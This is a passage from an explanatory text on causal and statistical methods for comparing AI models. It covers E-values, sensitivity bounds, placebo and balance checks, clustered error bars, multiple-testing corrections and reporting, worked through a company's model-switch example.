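Ding and VanderWeele (2014) derive another limit from this product in *Generalized Cornfield conditions for the risk difference*. At least one of the two factors must be no smaller than the square root of the gap, which here is √0.08, or about 28 percentage points. The limit is lower for a feature with more levels. With three levels, such as beginner, intermediate and expert, it is 20 points.

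The approach comes from the debate over smoking. The statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that the same genes might lead people both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. In 1959, Cornfield and colleagues asked how strong such a common cause would have to be to explain the link. In one study, smokers had 10.7 times the lung cancer risk of nonsmokers, so a yes-or-no cause that explained the whole link would have to be at least 10.7 times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers.

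The company can judge whether a 40-point difference is plausible by looking at a confounder it did record. Hard queries were 30 points less likely to be solved, and their share differed by 50 points between the models, so difficulty shifted the gap by 0.5 × 30 = 15 points. A hidden confounder about half as strong as difficulty would erase the new model's lead.

### E-values

VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, do a similar calculation with ratios. Let r be how many times as likely the outcome is with the hidden confounder as without it, and let s be how many times as common the confounder is in one group as in the other. The confounder can then change the observed ratio by at most a factor of

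B = r × s / (r + s − 1)

In their main example, babies fed only formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of a respiratory infection as babies who were only breastfed. The study hadn't adjusted for smoking. If smoking quadrupled the risk and was twice as common among mothers who used formula, B would be 1.6, and the true ratio would still be at least 3.9/1.6 = 2.4.

The E-value is how large r and s would both have to be, if they were equal, to explain the whole result. Setting r = s = E and B equal to the observed ratio RR gives

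E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a ratio of 3.9, the E-value is 7.3. The lower limit of the 95% confidence interval was 1.8, which has an E-value of 3.0, so a much weaker confounder could make the result compatible with no effect.

For the software company, the E-value depends on whether it counts failures or successes. The old model fails on 32% of queries and the new one on 24%, which gives a ratio of 1.33 and an E-value of 2.0. The new model succeeds on 76% and the old one on 68%, which gives a ratio of 1.12 and an E-value of 1.5. Both E-values are correct, so the company must state which one it is using.

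There is no general threshold for calling an E-value large. VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, recommend naming the likely confounders and comparing the E-value with the effects of recorded features. They discuss a review of 87 articles that used E-values, only 39% of which named a specific confounder that the study had missed. They also suspect that researchers report E-values more often when the values are large.

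### An estimate can pass the test and still be wrong

Young and Dillon (2026), in *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*, checked adjusted estimates against a randomized experiment. Microsoft switched on a new Windows feature for a random set of devices. On other devices, users could turn it on themselves, and those who did tended to use their computers more.

Careful adjustment of the data on voluntary users gave the same result as the experiment for a general performance measure, but not for the outcome that the feature was meant to change. The best adjusted estimate was that the feature made this outcome 54% less likely, while the experiment found that it made it 43% less likely.

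The wrong estimate easily passed a common sensitivity test, because a hidden confounder as strong as the strongest recorded one could not have reduced the effect to zero. But the recorded features explained almost none of the variation in the outcome, so this was a weak standard. The test also checks only whether an effect exists, not whether its size is right.

Young and Dillon therefore recommend testing against values other than zero, such as the cost of the change. If the new model is worth its higher price only when it solves at least 5 percentage points more of the queries, the software company should ask what would reduce the gap from 8 points to 5. A hidden feature with a 20-point effect would do so if its frequency differed by only 15 points between the groups being compared.

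### Bounds for missing results

Suppose the company also never learned the outcome of one in ten queries, for both models and at both difficulty levels. The table covers only the other nine. To get worst-case bounds, the company assumes first that all the missing queries failed and then that all of them succeeded:

- The new model's score is between 0.9 × 76% = 68.4% and 78.4%.
- The old model's score is between 0.9 × 68% = 61.2% and 71.2%.
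- The gap is therefore between −2.8 and 17.2 points.

So the missing results alone could reverse the ranking. These bounds are very cautious, because the lower one assumes that the new model failed every missing query and the old model solved every one. If the company assumes that each model solved between 50% and 80% of the missing queries, the gap is between 4.2 and 10.2 points. It could instead have staff check a random sample of those queries to estimate how many each model solved.

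Some results that look missing are failures. If a model times out, the customer gets no answer, so a company choosing between models should count the timeout as a failure. But if the company's own logging system crashed, the outcome is unknown.

Worst-case bounds can't replace the adjustment itself. Each query in the log also lacks the result the other model would have had. If the company allowed any value for those results, the range for the gap would always be 100 points wide and include zero.

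### Placebo checks

In a placebo check, the evaluator runs the same analysis where the true effect must be zero. For example, suppose that in the month before the launch, the router and the staff already chose between the two models, but the old model secretly answered every query. The company can compare the queries meant for the new model with the others, using the same adjustment for difficulty. Any remaining gap beyond chance must come from differences between the queries.

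If this placebo gap is 1 point with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 4, there is no clear sign of hidden confounding. But the interval still allows a bias of 4 points, half the new model's lead.

The other version uses an outcome that the model can't affect, such as whether the same customer's last query before the launch succeeded. If customers who got the new model also did better before the launch, they may be better at describing their problems. This check would miss a confounder that affects only the current query, such as an attached screenshot.

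A placebo check of the statistics compares two groups split at random from one model's results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a similar test on two samples from the same model. If such tests find a "significant" difference much more than 5% of the time, the error bars are too narrow. These tests can't reveal confounding, because the random split removes it.

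### Balance checks

After weighting or matching, the evaluator should check whether the two sides have become alike. A common measure is the standardized difference:

(average on one side − average on the other) / standard deviation

Researchers often accept standardized differences up to 0.1. Suppose that after weighting, 30% of the new model's queries and 26% of the old model's come from premium customers. The standard deviation of this yes-or-no feature is about 0.45, so the standardized difference is 0.04/0.45 = 0.09. If premium customers are 10 percentage points more likely to get their problem solved, the remaining imbalance adds only 0.4 points to the gap between the models' success rates.

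Averages can hide other differences. Two models' prompts might have the same average length even though one model got only medium-length prompts and the other got a mix of very short and very long ones. Comparing the spread as well as the average would reveal this.

Balance on recorded features doesn't show that unrecorded ones are balanced. In a randomized experiment, chance assigns the model without regard to any feature, so good balance on the recorded features is a sign that the randomization worked. With weighting or matching, the recorded features balance because the evaluator adjusted for them. The company's balance table would look just as good if 60% of the new model's customers and 20% of the old model's were experienced, a difference large enough to explain the whole gap.

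### Error bars for related items

The checks so far deal with bias, but the gap may also be partly due to chance. When both models answer the same items, the evaluator should analyze the difference on each item, as described earlier. This isn't possible with the company's log, because each query has only one answer.

Items can also be related to each other. For example, DROP is a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions wrong. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add a term for items that belong together:

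SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)

Here s_i is the score on item i, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers all pairs of different items in the same cluster. If scores in the same cluster tend to be high or low together, the sum is positive and the standard error grows. For an Anthropic model on DROP, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the 9,622 questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. To compare two models on such a test, the evaluator uses the same formula with each item's score difference in place of its score.

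The software company's gap has a standard error of 1.5 points if every query is independent. But some customers sent many queries. If clustering by customer raises the standard error to 2 points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 12 points.

An AI judge adds another kind of error. If the measured gap varies across judges with a standard deviation of 2 points, then an evaluation with one judge has a standard error of at least 2 points, however many answers it covers. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes this point. In the safety and ideology applications of *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than ones that also accounted for factors such as the choice of judge and the wording of its prompt.

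### Small subgroups and false alarms

In an example with typical values, Miller calculates that a benchmark needs about 969 independent items to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point gap between two models. Under the same assumptions, a subgroup of 50 items gives the same chance of detection only if the gap is at least about 13 points. A nonsignificant result for a small subgroup is therefore weak evidence that the models perform equally well on it.

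Testing many subgroups causes the opposite problem. If the company tests 20 topics at the 5% level and the new model's true lead is the same in all of them, it will get one false alarm on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so the p-value for each topic must be below 0.25%. This makes real differences harder to detect, so it helps to choose a few important subgroups in advance. If the lead looks unusually small for billing questions, with a p-value of 3%, the company should treat that as a hypothesis and test it on next month's queries. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, calculates paired and clustered standard errors and corrects for multiple tests.

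### Current guidance

*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, recommends that evaluators report standard errors or intervals, run each item several times, and calculate in advance how many items they need. It also recommends adjusting prompts and settings on one set of items and reporting results on another. It doesn't cover how to interpret results, so an evaluator could follow all of it and still publish a confounded comparison.

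*New Report*, published by the US standards institute NIST in February 2026, points out that the right error bar depends on the estimand. Benchmark accuracy is a model's accuracy on the items in a fixed benchmark, while generalized accuracy is its accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy need wider error bars because the benchmark might have contained other items. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. A buyer usually cares about generalized accuracy, since the buyer's own questions won't be in the benchmark.

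### Can training logs make a comparison more precise?

Comparisons between two ways of building a model also contain noise from training, because repeating a training run with different random choices gives slightly different accuracy. Huang (2026), in *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?*, tried to remove some of this noise without extra runs. He trained three kinds of image classifier on three datasets, 50 times each, and recorded statistics along the way, including the validation loss (a measure of error on images kept out of training) a third of the way through training.

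If runs with a low early loss usually end with a higher accuracy, part of the variation between runs is predictable, and we can subtract it:

adjusted accuracy = accuracy − θ × (early loss − the same model's average early loss)

The number θ is the slope that best predicts accuracy from early loss. The subtracted part averages to zero for each model, so Huang keeps the raw gap and uses the adjustment only to calculate the gap's error bar.

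He fits θ and the average loss separately for each model because the model affects its own training log. Suppose one model learns faster, so it has a lower early loss and a higher final accuracy. A single regression on both models' runs could attribute part of its better accuracy to the lower loss and remove that part from the gap, which is the same mistake as adjusting for a mediator.

With 50 runs per model, adjustment narrowed the confidence interval by 2% to 9% in eight of nine comparisons. With 10 runs, it widened the interval in all nine, because 10 runs were too few to estimate θ well. In a placebo check, Huang split one model's runs into two fake models, so the true difference was zero. The adjusted 95% intervals included zero 94.8% of the time on average.

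The adjustment variable should be chosen in advance because the logs contain so many candidates, between 672 and 1,719 per combination of model and dataset. When Huang had a program pick the statistic that correlated best with final accuracy, the adjustment increased the variance in six of nine combinations. Each combination had at least one useful statistic in hindsight, but with only about 40 runs, the strongest correlation was often a coincidence.

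The practical benefit was small. The largest improvement was equivalent to adding about 10 runs to the original 50, and every gap was already more than ten times its margin of error. The method would matter more for two nearly tied models that researchers have the budget to train dozens of times.

### What to report

The table lists what a report on an adjusted comparison should contain, with the software company's entries.

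| Part of the report | The company's entry |
|---|---|
| Estimand | Share of next month's queries solved if the new model answers all of them, minus the share if the old model does |
| Diagram | model ← difficulty → success, plus unrecorded reasons for staff overrides that may affect both model and success |
| Target mix | 60% easy and 40% hard, from the company's forecast |
| Raw scores | New model 65.5%, old model 72.5%, gap −7 points |
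| Adjusted scores | New model 76%, old model 68%, gap 8 points (95% interval 4 to 12, clustered by customer) |
| Overlap | At least 500 queries per model at each difficulty level; the old model answered none in Japanese, so the result excludes them |
| Balance | All recorded features within 0.1 standard deviations after weighting |
| Missing results | 10% for each model; gap between −3 and 17 points in the worst cases |
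| Sensitivity | A hidden feature worth 20 points must differ in frequency by 40 points to remove the gap, or by 15 to reduce it to 5 |
| Placebo check | 1 point before the launch (95% interval −2 to 4) |
| Fixed beforehand | Difficulty labels, target mix, the 5-point requirement and the 20 topics to test |
| Found afterwards | A smaller lead on billing questions, to be tested on new data |

The new model is probably better, but the company can't be confident that it is 5 points better. The confidence interval goes down to 4 points even if there is no hidden confounding, and the staff's overrides could have added to the gap. Before paying for the switch, the company could assign 4,000 of next month's queries to each model at random. That would give a margin of error of 2 to 3 points, and the company wouldn't need to know why the staff preferred one model for certain customers.
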